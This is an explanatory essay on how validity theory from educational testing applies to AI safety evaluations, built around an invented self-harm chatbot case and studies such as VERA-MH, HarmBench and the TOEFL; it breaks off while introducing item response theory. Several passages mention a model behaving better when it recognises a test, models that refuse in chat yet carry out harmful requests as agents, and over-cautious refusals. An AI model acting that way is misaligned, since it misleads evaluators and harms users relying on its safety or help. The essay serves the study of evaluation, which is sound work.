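# What a validity argument for an AI safety evaluation claim would have to contain

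## What a safety evaluation measures and what validity means

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when a prompt, conversation or task gives it the opportunity to do harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments and outside auditors run them too. The result is usually a number, such as the share of the model's responses that a person or another model labelled unsafe. Developers then treat that number as evidence for the much broader claim that the model is safe for some group of people or some kind of use. A validity argument sets out each inference between the ratings and that claim, along with the evidence for and against it. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have argued for about a century over what justifies drawing a conclusion about a person from a test score.

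### From a prompt to a release decision

OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure to explain why chatbots need testing in this area. The paper, by a team from the mental health company Spring Health, studies VERA-MH, an open-source safety evaluation whose steps are typical.

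Any such test starts from a construct, the property the testers want to measure. Here it is the tendency to respond safely to a user at risk of suicide. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so the testers write items, each of which is one test prompt, scenario or task. The items in VERA-MH are based on ten profiles of imaginary users, which clinicians wrote to cover four levels of suicide risk and three degrees of openness about it. A language model played each user and held a conversation of up to 20 turns with the chatbot under test. With ten profiles, three user models and three chatbots, this came to 90 conversations.

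Then a person, called a rater, or a large language model, called an LLM judge, labels what the chatbots wrote. LLM judges are usually used because people are slow and expensive. Bentley and colleagues used both. Three licensed clinicians from a pool of six read each conversation and rated the chatbot on five dimensions, including whether it detected the risk, asked a direct question to confirm the risk, and guided the user towards human care. The ratings ran from "Best Practice" through "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" to "High Potential for Harm", and the worst thing the chatbot did determined the rating. Four LLM judges applied the same scoring guide to the same conversations.

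The evaluation then combines the labels into an aggregate score, often the unsafe rate, which is the share of a model's responses labelled unsafe. A long exchange with a suicidal user counts as one entry in that percentage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of published safety benchmarks, describes the result as a proxy of a proxy, because prompts stand in for an abstract idea of safety, and then outputs and numbers stand in for that. Only 38% of the benchmarks in the review tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

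The developer then puts the number in a system card, the report it publishes with a model, next to a plain-language sentence about how the model behaves. The people who decide on release may rely on that sentence, sometimes as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Bentley and colleagues write that their benchmark measures performance under specific testing conditions, and they warn against misusing it as a comprehensive certification.

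An invented case, simpler than VERA-MH, shows the whole chain. A developer gives its chatbot 200 scenarios about self-harm. The chatbot answers each one 5 times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. One LLM judge labels all 1,000 responses and marks 20 of them (2%) unsafe. The developer writes in the system card that the model is safe for people in distress, and releases the model. It expects about 100,000 such conversations each week. The developer's claim is about people in distress, but its evidence is one judge's labels for 1,000 responses to written scenarios, and no people in distress took part in the test.

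### Reliability and validity

A developer who doubts the 2% figure might have the judge label the same 1,000 responses again. If the judge marks the same 20, its labels are consistent. Such consistency is part of reliability, the degree to which a score would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement. A score that varies widely at random supports very little, but a reliable score can still be wrong if the same error repeats each time. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives the example of an incorrect answer key. Everyone who marks with that key arrives at the same wrong scores. Errors of this kind reduce validity without affecting reliability.

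LLM judges can fail in this way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. On one benchmark, MT-Bench, a judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that chose only on quality would pick the first and second positions equally often. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest coefficient above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. It also had the worst position bias of the 21 judges, with its choices between the two positions 19 percentage points away from an even split. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always chose the first answer would earn a perfect test-retest score. Truong and Koyejo explain more generally in their 2026 textbook, *AI Measurement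 Science*, that a judge's systematic bias can be reliable, and reliability analysis then won't detect it.

Position bias cannot arise when a judge sees a single response and labels it safe or unsafe, so the Qwen result does not carry over directly to a safety test. VERA-MH provides a milder case that does. Each of its four judges rated the same conversations five times and agreed with itself at between 0.92 and 0.98, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the judges caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus had placed at "High Potential for Harm". Judges this consistent would presumably miss most of the same cases on every rerun. Some of the misses may be the clinicians' mistakes, since the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. Even so, measuring the judges' self-agreement would not reveal the misses.

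Agreement among several LLM judges also does little to show that their scores are valid. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three people assessed answers about European Court of Human Rights cases. The LLM judges agreed with each other on comprehensiveness far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score. Because the people agreed so little, their average is an unreliable standard, and the weak correlations are weaker evidence of the judges' errors than they seem. The study does show that models can share a pattern of judgment that people do not.

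The *Standards* define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for ...". They explicitly reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test", which is a mistake under this definition. The same 2% could be decent evidence that this month's chatbot does better than last month's on the same 200 scenarios, but poor evidence that the chatbot is safe for people in distress. The developer has to support each interpretation separately.

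### How validity came to belong to an interpretation

Testers originally judged validity by correlation. *On Validity* (Lauwaert, 2023), a history of the concept, begins with the correlation coefficient, which Karl Pearson invented in 1896. Testers used it to compare scores with an outside measure, called a criterion, and considered the test valid if the two were correlated. As late as 1946, the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". This works only if the criterion is itself sound, and for many tests nobody could find a sound one. For school examinations, some researchers preferred content validity, in which subject experts check that the items are a fair sample of the course.

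Neither method helps much with a property like anxiety, which has no agreed outside measure and no syllabus to sample from. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to validate a test of such a property. They defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows in test performance. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he hears that he has failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. So the investigator gathers more results and finds that the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). They have almost no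 relation to social class or vocational aim, which counts against the ambition interpretation. The anxiety interpretation gains support as its predictions come true and those of rival interpretations fail. The invented developer has the same problem, because it has no authoritative record of harm to distressed users to compare with its 2%, and it is easy to think of other explanations for a low unsafe rate.

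Textbooks went on to teach content, criterion and construct validity side by side. In 1980 the psychologist Robert Guion described the scheme as "something of a holy trinity representing three different roads to psychometric salvation". The scheme was weak in practice because a test developer could choose whichever kind of validity the test happened to show and ignore the other two.

Jane Loevinger argued in 1957 that construct validity was the whole of validity, and Samuel Messick later developed the full account. His 1989 definition, which Lauwaert quotes, makes validity "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Correlations with a criterion and expert review of the items became two kinds of evidence for that judgment. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick stated that validity is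 a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test. He applied this to any coding or summary of observed behaviour, so it also covers an unsafe rate from an LLM judge. He also held that validity is a matter of degree, and his *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) added that new findings can raise or lower it over time.

Messick named two threats to any interpretation. The first, construct underrepresentation, means that the test leaves out part of the construct. If all 200 scenarios feature users who state their intentions openly, the evaluation leaves out guarded users. This risk is real. In VERA-MH, clinicians' ratings of how openly the simulated users spoke matched the instructions behind those users only 36.5% of the time. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, means that something other than the construct affects the score. For example, a judge could pass any response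 that contains a crisis line number, even if the rest of the response is cold.

Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, which is still disputed. The 2014 definition still ties the interpretation of scores to their use. Cizek calls this "a flaw in the very definition of validity", because what a score means and whether anyone should act on it are different questions. Messick had also listed everything that might count as evidence, and later critics objected that researchers could not tell which questions to answer first or how much evidence was enough.

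### The parts of an argument

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a way of organising such questions in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), a book about how people justify claims outside formal logic. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through its best-known example. A speaker claims that Harry is a British subject. When a listener asks what this is based on, the speaker gives data, namely that Harry was born in Bermuda. To get from the data to the claim, the speaker needs a warrant, which is a general rule that justifies the step. Here the rule is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If the listener doubts the rule, the speaker offers backing, in this case the statutes on nationality in the British colonies. A rebuttal is a circumstance that would make the rule inapplicable to Harry, such as his parents having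 been aliens or his having since become an American. Because the rule has exceptions, the claim should carry a qualifier such as "presumably".

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, apply part of this scheme to HarmBench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. They write that the score on its own is only a tally of the prompts a model passed and failed. The claim that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently needs the warrant that a single tendency to refuse drives the responses.

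In the invented case, the data are the judge's labels, 20 unsafe out of 1,000. The claim is that the model is safe for people in distress, and it has no qualifier. The system card leaves out the warrant, which is roughly that if an LLM judge rarely marks a chatbot's responses to self-harm scenarios unsafe, the chatbot will generally respond safely to people in distress. Backing for this warrant would have to include evidence that clinicians agree with the judge's labels and that the scenarios resemble what distressed people type. One rebuttal is that the judge may overlook a whole type of harm, such as warm agreement with a user's hopelessness. Another is that the chatbot may have recognised the scenarios as a test and behaved better than it otherwise would. If either is true, the 2% is still an accurate record of the judge's labels, but it is no longer a reason to believe the system card's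 claim.

This can happen even when the evaluation is good. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety evaluations with laboratory experiments, which can be careful and informative but still fail to support a broader conclusion. For example, a drug that slows the growth of cancer cells in a dish may do nothing in an animal if it never reaches the tumour.

The developer's warrant is hard to test because it combines several steps between the judge's labels and a conclusion about strangers in distress. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed breaking such a warrant into a chain of smaller inferences, each needing its own evidence.

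## Validity as an argument checked step by step

Messick's critics wanted to know which evidence to collect first and how much would be enough. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) saw the same gap in the professional testing standards of the time, which explained how to carry out particular kinds of study but gave little help in choosing among them. He warned that without this guidance, researchers would tend to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get and, in the worst case, treat one easy kind as a complete answer.

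His solution was to write out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion, list what each step assumes, and test the assumptions most likely to be wrong. He developed the approach in an article in 1992, a handbook chapter in 2006 and a long restatement in 2013.

### Stating the claim and testing it

Kane's main example is an algebra test that a college uses to send new students either to calculus or to a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra skills, and that the cutoff score separates students who are ready for calculus from those who are not. It also relies on assumptions that people rarely state, such as that the remedial course works and that students who pass the test would gain little from the course.

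Some of these assumptions need no study. Most calculus problems are hard even to write down without algebra, so an experiment to confirm that calculus requires it would add almost nothing. The cutoff is much easier to doubt, and the college would learn a lot by checking whether students above it generally pass calculus and students below it generally fail. Kane wrote that an argument of this kind is "no stronger than its weakest links", so researchers should spend their effort on those links. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, credits him with making validation practical by setting priorities among claims.

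In Kane's terms, the interpretation/use argument is the chain of inferences and assumptions that runs from test performance to a conclusion, and on to any decision based on it. The validity argument is the critical evaluation of that chain, with the evidence for and against each step. In the invented case of the self-harm chatbot, the developer could write the interpretation/use argument in a page or two before running any scenarios. The validity argument would require clinicians, repeated tests and information about real users, and the result might be that the chain does not hold.

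Newton (2013), in *Two Kinds of Argument?*, concludes that there is only one argument, the validity argument. He may be right logically, since evaluating a chain of reasoning requires including it. Stating the reasoning separately from its evaluation is still useful in practice, because outsiders can challenge a developer's published assumptions even when the developer has tested none of them.

Each check has its own assumptions. If clinicians relabel the responses that an LLM judge has labelled, someone can ask whether the clinicians are right, and then how anyone would know. Kane accepts that this could go on forever. He recommends taking some things as settled, as scientists usually do, until there is a specific reason to doubt them. A psychologist who measures reaction times doesn't first re-establish the physics of the electronic timer. AI evaluators have less settled knowledge to rely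 on. They can trust a script to count 20 labels, but after the misses in VERA-MH they can't assume that a new LLM judge will label a conversation as a clinician would.

### The four inferences

In *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, Brennan (2013) summarizes Kane's mature approach as two steps, stating the claims and evaluating them, with four types of inference.

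The scoring inference goes from what the model did to a recorded score. The generalization inference goes from that score to the score the evaluator would expect over similar items, runs and raters. People make this second inference without noticing it. In Kane's example, a teacher says that John got a 60 on the placement test, but leaves out that he took it on May 6 in auditorium B and that Professor Jones marked it. The teacher is assuming that the date, room and marker made no difference. A developer who reports "2% unsafe" without naming the judge or the scenarios is likewise assuming that the choice of judge and scenarios made no difference.

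The extrapolation inference goes from expected test performance to behaviour in real use. Kane saw no sharp line between extrapolation and generalization, because testers hardly ever sample at random from everything they want to draw conclusions about. The decision inference goes from a conclusion about behaviour to an action such as release, and depends on values as well as facts.

The table fills in the four inferences for the invented developer, using Toulmin's terms.

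| Inference | Warrant | Main assumptions | Backing | A typical rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from responses to 2% | The judge's labels match the labels that expert clinicians would give. | The scoring guide covers the harms that matter, and the judge applies it correctly. | Clinicians label a sample of the same responses without seeing the judge's labels. | The judge passes harmful advice when the chatbot words it kindly. |
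| Generalization: from 2% to the expected rate | Similar scenarios, new runs and other competent judges would give about 2%. | The 200 scenarios fairly represent a defined pool, and five runs of each are enough. | The developer repeats the test with new scenarios, runs and judges, and measures how far the rate moves. | All 20 unsafe responses came from 4 scenarios, and another set of 200 might contain one such scenario or nine. |
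| Extrapolation: from the expected rate to real use | The chatbot treats people in distress much as it treats the scenarios. | The scenarios resemble real conversations, and the chatbot does not behave better because it recognises a test. | Clinicians review a sample of real conversations, with privacy protections, and compare the rates. | Real users reach the subject after 40 messages, while the scenarios open with it. |
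| Decision: from real use to release | A chatbot with this rate of unsafe responses should go on sale. | The benefits outweigh the harms, and no group of users bears far more of the harm. | The developer sets a limit before the test, with reasons, and compares release with the alternatives. | At 100,000 conversations a week, 2% means 2,000 conversations with an unsafe response. |

Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for a fault in another. Suppose the judge catches only half of the unsafe responses and never flags a safe one. The measured rate of 2% then corresponds to a true rate of 4% in the test. If the developer collected 100,000 responses instead of 1,000, it would become very confident in the wrong rate, because more data strengthens the generalization inference but doesn't correct the scoring.

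Small doubts about each step also add up. Kane does not attach probabilities to the steps, but if each of the four inferences had an independent 90% chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 66% chance. A developer who describes every step as "well supported" may therefore still have a weak conclusion.

The damage from a failed step depends on its place in the argument. If the algebra test demands too much reading, the college can no longer trust its conclusions about algebra or about readiness for calculus. If the test measures algebra well but fails to predict success in calculus, perhaps because the instructor teaches the necessary algebra in class, the college can still use the scores to judge students' algebra. Similarly, the developer could decide that 2% is too high for release and still keep its estimate of how the chatbot behaves. An error in the judge's labels would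 undermine both the estimate and the decision.

The length of the chain depends on the claim, because more ambitious claims require more support (Kane, 2013, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*). Kane points out that the same reading test could support a statement about answering questions on passages, reading comprehension, verbal aptitude or intelligence, and that each interpretation needs a different argument. "This judge marked 20 of these 1,000 responses unsafe" needs little more than an accurate record. "Clinicians would call about 2% of the chatbot's responses to such scenarios unsafe" needs evidence for scoring and generalization. "The model is safe for people in distress" also needs evidence for extrapolation and some account of how low the rate must be to count as safe.

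### A complete argument: the TOEFL

The Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) is an exam that universities use to judge whether applicants can study in English. Its maker, Educational Testing Service, spent more than a decade redesigning it and launched the new version in 2005. *Building a Validity Argument for the Test of English as a Foreign Language* (Chapelle, Enright and Jamieson, 2008) organises the research from that project into a single argument. The researchers first looked for a definition of language proficiency to build on, but the experts could not agree on one. Kane's approach let the researchers start instead from the conclusion that universities wanted to draw from the scores.

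The argument adds two inferences to Kane's four, making six. One addition, domain description, comes first in the argument and connects university work to the tasks on the test. To support it, researchers surveyed teachers and students about which language tasks mattered for their courses. They also built a large collection of the English that students meet on American campuses, from lectures and textbooks to office hours. The other addition, explanation, attributes the expected score to an underlying academic language proficiency. To support it, researchers studied how test-takers approached the reading tasks, compared the language of essays with different scores, and checked whether scores on the parts of the test were related as theories of proficiency predicted.

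For scoring, the team tried out its marking guides on sample answers and revised them. For generalization, it measured how much scores depended on the choice of task and rater. In the speaking section, adding tasks improved the dependability of scores more than adding raters did, and the 2005 test had six speaking tasks. To support extrapolation, researchers compared scores with students' assessments of their own English, instructors' judgments and placement in English courses, and found positive relationships. For decisions, Educational Testing Service gave universities guidance on setting their own cutoffs and sponsored a study of whether the new test changed how teachers taught English.

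Even with these resources, the evidence for extrapolation was indirect, since students' opinions of their own English are a rough substitute for observing them in a seminar. The test's owner also ran or paid for much of the research. But a reader can see which study is meant to support each step and object to that study in particular. The hypothetical chatbot developer has nothing like the TOEFL's domain description, because its writers made up 200 scenarios without first finding out what people in distress type. The developer would also have less time to fill this gap, because developers often replace a chatbot within months.

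### Arguments for AI benchmarks

AI researchers have begun to adapt Kane's method. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the central idea in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of additional assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. The formula means that M(F) and A together imply I. The measurements alone are usually not enough to imply it.

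The procedure has four steps. The researcher defines the intended inference, specifies the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The researcher then repeats the steps with the narrower inference. The first two steps produce Kane's interpretation/use argument, and the last two produce the validity argument.

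Freiesleben and Zezulka give the most exact conditions for generalization. A benchmark yields an empirical error, which is the average error over the n items in the test data:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures the difference between them. The researcher wants the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the population the items came from. The step to R(f) is justified if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them, though weaker conditions sometimes suffice. The invented developer would struggle to meet the second condition because its writers composed the scenarios rather than drawing them from a population. It would also violate the first if it had trained the chatbot on the same scenarios.

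The formula also shows why a safety evaluation needs Kane's scoring inference, which Freiesleben and Zezulka do not treat as a separate step. In the benchmarks they study, each item comes with its correct answer, yᵢ. A self-harm scenario has no such answer, so the judge has to decide whether each new response is safe, and any mistake it makes is included in the average.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's case study of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, shows how narrowing a claim can make it easier to support. Researchers had treated falling error rates on ImageNet as progress in image classification generally. When a later team rebuilt the test set using the original method, the models performed about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also changed little on several other image benchmarks, while absolute scores dropped. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore support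 a claim about which models are better and advise caution about absolute error rates. A safety developer might likewise find that the evidence supports "the new chatbot does better than the old one" but not "2% unsafe". That could justify replacing the old chatbot with the new one, but it would not show that either is safe enough for people in distress, because that depends on how often they cause harm.

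The same paper examines a case in which researchers looked for something and did not find it, much like a developer whose tests find little harm. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 submitted models used years of survey data to try to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. All performed poorly. The best score for predicting school grades was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. These results showed that predictions from the kind of data typically available are likely to be poor, but not that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features, and later interviews found influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family. Similarly, testers may find a low unsafe rate because the chatbot rarely does harm, or because their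 scenarios did not bring it out.

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what it is about. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, which cannot. Its example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a model answers such questions accurately, a researcher must mainly show that the benchmark covers the subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings. A claim about scientific question-answering in general also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict it, for example a correlation with real graduate exams. A claim that the model has general reasoning ability needs all of this and more, including evidence that the score does not simply reflect memorised facts.

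Salaudeen and colleagues organise the evidence by five kinds of validity (content, criterion, construct, external and consequential) rather than by Kane's chain. This brings back some of the old categories that let test developers choose whichever kind of evidence suited them. To prevent such selective choice, they let the claim determine which kinds matter most and require stronger evidence when the gap between the measurement and the claim is wider. The approach also helps people who must use an existing benchmark, because a test that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. In these terms, the invented developer measured a criterion (the judge's labels on a set of scenarios) but made a claim about a construct (safety).

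*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) applies Kane's four inferences to its own scheme for rating how well a developer has built an AI agent, a program in which a language model calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Three LLM judges read an agent's code and documentation and rate 40 capabilities, such as whether anything stops the agent from running indefinitely. Fixed rules turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 stripes. Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public agents and concluded that they had evidence for only parts of the scoring and generalization inferences.

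For scoring, software confirmed that each passage a judge quoted appeared in the cited file, but nobody had yet checked whether the passages supported the ratings. For generalization, a fresh panel of judges read the same evidence and assigned the same level to 27 of the 30 agents. In a separate comparison using different evidence, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. The levels were therefore fairly repeatable on fixed evidence but depended heavily on which files the judges read. All the judges came from one model family, so even the repeatable results are weak evidence of what other judges would decide.

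The weak point in AgentStripes was the extrapolation inference, which holds that a low level reflects missing or weak safeguards in the agent, not missing evidence. The scheme could not settle a level for 12 of the 30 agents, because judges had declined to rate capabilities that the rules required. In every case, the judges who declined pointed to material in the agent's release that nobody had shown them. Naik and colleagues therefore gave these agents a range and called their level undetermined. They had no evidence for the decision inference and had planned no study of it, so they rule out using a level to certify an agent or accept it for deployment. They also disclose that they revised the rules after seeing results on these same 30 agents, so a fair test will need new agents.

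### Can a developer choose a convenient claim?

Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence is good practice in these examples, but developers could also misuse it. A company could validate the statement that its judge marked 2% of responses unsafe, announce that it has a validated safety evaluation, and let readers assume that broader safety claims have been validated too. Kane leaves room for this. He writes that interpretations are "made, not found" and accepts that researchers can sometimes strengthen their case by changing the interpretation to fit the data.

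Kane replies that the argument includes the reasoning people actually use when they apply a score, whether or not anyone has written it down. If the people who approve a release rely on the idea that the chatbot is safe for users in distress, that idea is part of the argument and needs evidence, even if the system card makes a more modest claim. In the 2013 article, Kane adds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that depends on it. Anyone who wants to use the score must also evaluate the consequences, and bad enough consequences can make the use unacceptable. The developer can limit its claim to the fact that one judge marked 20 responses unsafe, but that claim gives it no reason to release the chatbot.

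This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to compare the claim the developer tested with the claim people rely on, and Kane's method does not specify who. Naik and colleagues made this comparison for their own scheme and published the gaps. A company that writes the scenarios, chooses the judge, words the system card and decides on the release has less reason to be so strict, so someone outside the company needs to make the comparison.

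An outsider could confirm that the evidence supports every step and still be wrong about the model. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013), a reply to Kane, illustrates this with phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. Their interpretations of phlogiston measurements could count as valid by the evidence of the time, although phlogiston does not exist. The psychologist Denny Borsboom avoids that result by making validity depend on whether the property being measured exists and causes the scores.

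## Validity as proof that the test measures a real property

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) calls a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand up the tube. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017) says more briefly that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that scores on the test measure that attribute.

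The main attraction of this account is that a good argument cannot make up for a false conclusion. *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) explains that no device can measure a trait that does not exist. The account also requires the property to cause the test results, whereas earlier testers accepted a correlation. Under Guilford's 1946 rule, ice cream sales would be a valid test of how many people drown, because both rise in summer. Borsboom's conditions rule this out because drownings do not make people buy ice cream.

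On this account, the invented chatbot developer could check its judge against clinicians, repeat the test with new scenarios, get 2% every time, and still not have a valid measure. The 2% measures a tendency to respond safely only if the chatbot has such a tendency and that tendency produces the judge's labels.

### What kind of property safety could be

If safety were one property, as temperature is, a safer model would tend to do better on every kind of safety test. It could instead be several properties, such as refusing dangerous requests, telling the truth and noticing distress. Each of these might have its own valid test, but the average of the test scores would not measure any of them.

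Safety could also be a relation between a model, its users and its setting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe safety as not posing relevant dangers, and point out that harm usually depends on what happens after the model responds. For example, the same accurate answer about medication doses may help a nurse and endanger someone planning an overdose, so the same chatbot can be safe in a hospital and unsafe on a crisis line. If safety is such a relation, a test of the model's responses alone measures only the model's contribution to it.

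Researchers who build benchmarks often leave open whether their test measures a real property. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A language model screened 2,189 articles, and 29 experts then selected and coded the final set. Most articles (78.2%) defined the property being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the property was a composite of several abilities.

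Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, even by a loose standard that counted authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. When comparing results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The coding was imperfect. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

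### Leaving part of the property out

Messick identifies two threats to a score, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. On Borsboom's account, the first means that part of the property cannot affect the score, and the second means that something other than the property affects it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a large case of underrepresentation. Many safety tests work like questionnaires, in which a model reads a short description of a situation and judges it or states what it would do. One item in the TrustLLM test casts the model as a babysitter and offers two actions, exposing the child to something potentially lethal or keeping the child safe. Developers increasingly use the same models in agents, where software around the model, called a scaffold, gives the model information, tools and memory. To draw conclusions about an agent from a questionnaire,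 a tester has to assume that the model's answers match how it would behave inside a scaffold, and that it would respond to real situations as it does to described ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt the first assumption because the two settings differ in four ways. An agent has to find the morally important fact among emails, files and chat messages, while a questionnaire gives it outright. The agent also builds its own sequence of actions instead of choosing from a list. It receives feedback and adapts over many steps, and its scaffold prompts it to plan and remember. An agent could do something harmful through a series of steps that each look innocent, but no item in the babysitter format would allow it to do that.

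The paper's most direct evidence comes from studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, without any special prompt to defeat their safety training. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence in the paper is less relevant here. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, which shows that scaffolds can change what a model is able to do, but not that they change what it tends to do. The paper acknowledges that the question is still open. It gives strong reasons not to assume that a model's answers predict its actions as an agent, but it does not show that the answers carry no information about those actions.

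The objection applies less to the invented chatbot, because in the test scenarios it replies to a distressed user, as it would in use. The test therefore records the behaviour itself rather than a statement about it. The same scenarios would provide little evidence about an agent that could also read the user's messages and contact the user's family.

### Measuring something else

HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, contains a clear case of irrelevant variance. A quarter of its items ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text, and Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model does so depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that never memorised a song's lyrics can pass an item that asks for them without any inclination to refuse.

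Refusals are ambiguous too. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, notes that a score of "refused" or "answered" cannot distinguish a safe model from one that was over-cautious, incapable or confused by the instruction. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing such skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. For example, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, its makers can measure how well each model handles the format alone and account for that.

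Irrelevant variance leaves traces in the results, because the affected items behave differently from the rest, but underrepresentation does not. The developer cannot learn how the chatbot treats users missing from the scenarios by analysing its 1,000 responses more carefully, so it has to study the users to find that gap.

### Comparing tests with one another

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking what a test measures by comparing it with other tests. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests that are supposed to measure the same property. It is stronger when the tests use different methods, since two questionnaires may agree only because some people tick "yes" to everything. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different properties.

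*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, was an early use of this reasoning on safety benchmarks. It found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which is the practice the title refers to. The correlation meant that these benchmarks lacked discriminant evidence, but it did not prove that they measured only capability, because the more capable models may also have had better safety training, which could produce the same correlation.

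In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety benchmarks agree with each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label, such as "bias" or "refusal", and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly, so a developer could change its standing on "refusal" by choosing a different refusal benchmark.

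The benchmarks may agree weakly because some are bad tests, or because they are good tests of different things that share a name. Desai and colleagues assigned the labels themselves and made them fairly broad, so some of the disagreement may come from how they grouped the benchmarks.

Their result for one benchmark, a question-answering test of social bias called BBQ, is easier to interpret. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, presumably because a model that reasons well about a passage also picks the correct answer. The correlation matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. Shared methods also had an effect. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more than benchmarks with the same label.

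### Looking for a common safety dimension

Correlations between whole benchmarks cannot show whether the items within one benchmark measure the same thing. If a model refuses one request and complies with another, the second may test a different property, or it may simply be a harder test of the same one. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, helps to separate these explanations. A common version is:

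P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's position on the property, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from models below it. The function σ turns the result into a probability. If one property drives all the responses, a single θ for each model should predict them about as well as several would.

Stewart and colleagues looked for a suitable test in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety benchmarks. HELM Safety scores could in principle reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is a good candidate for a real property because developers deliberately train models to have it. Four of the five benchmarks seemed to target this tendency, but on three of those the models' average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, too high to tell the models apart. That left HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 usable items.

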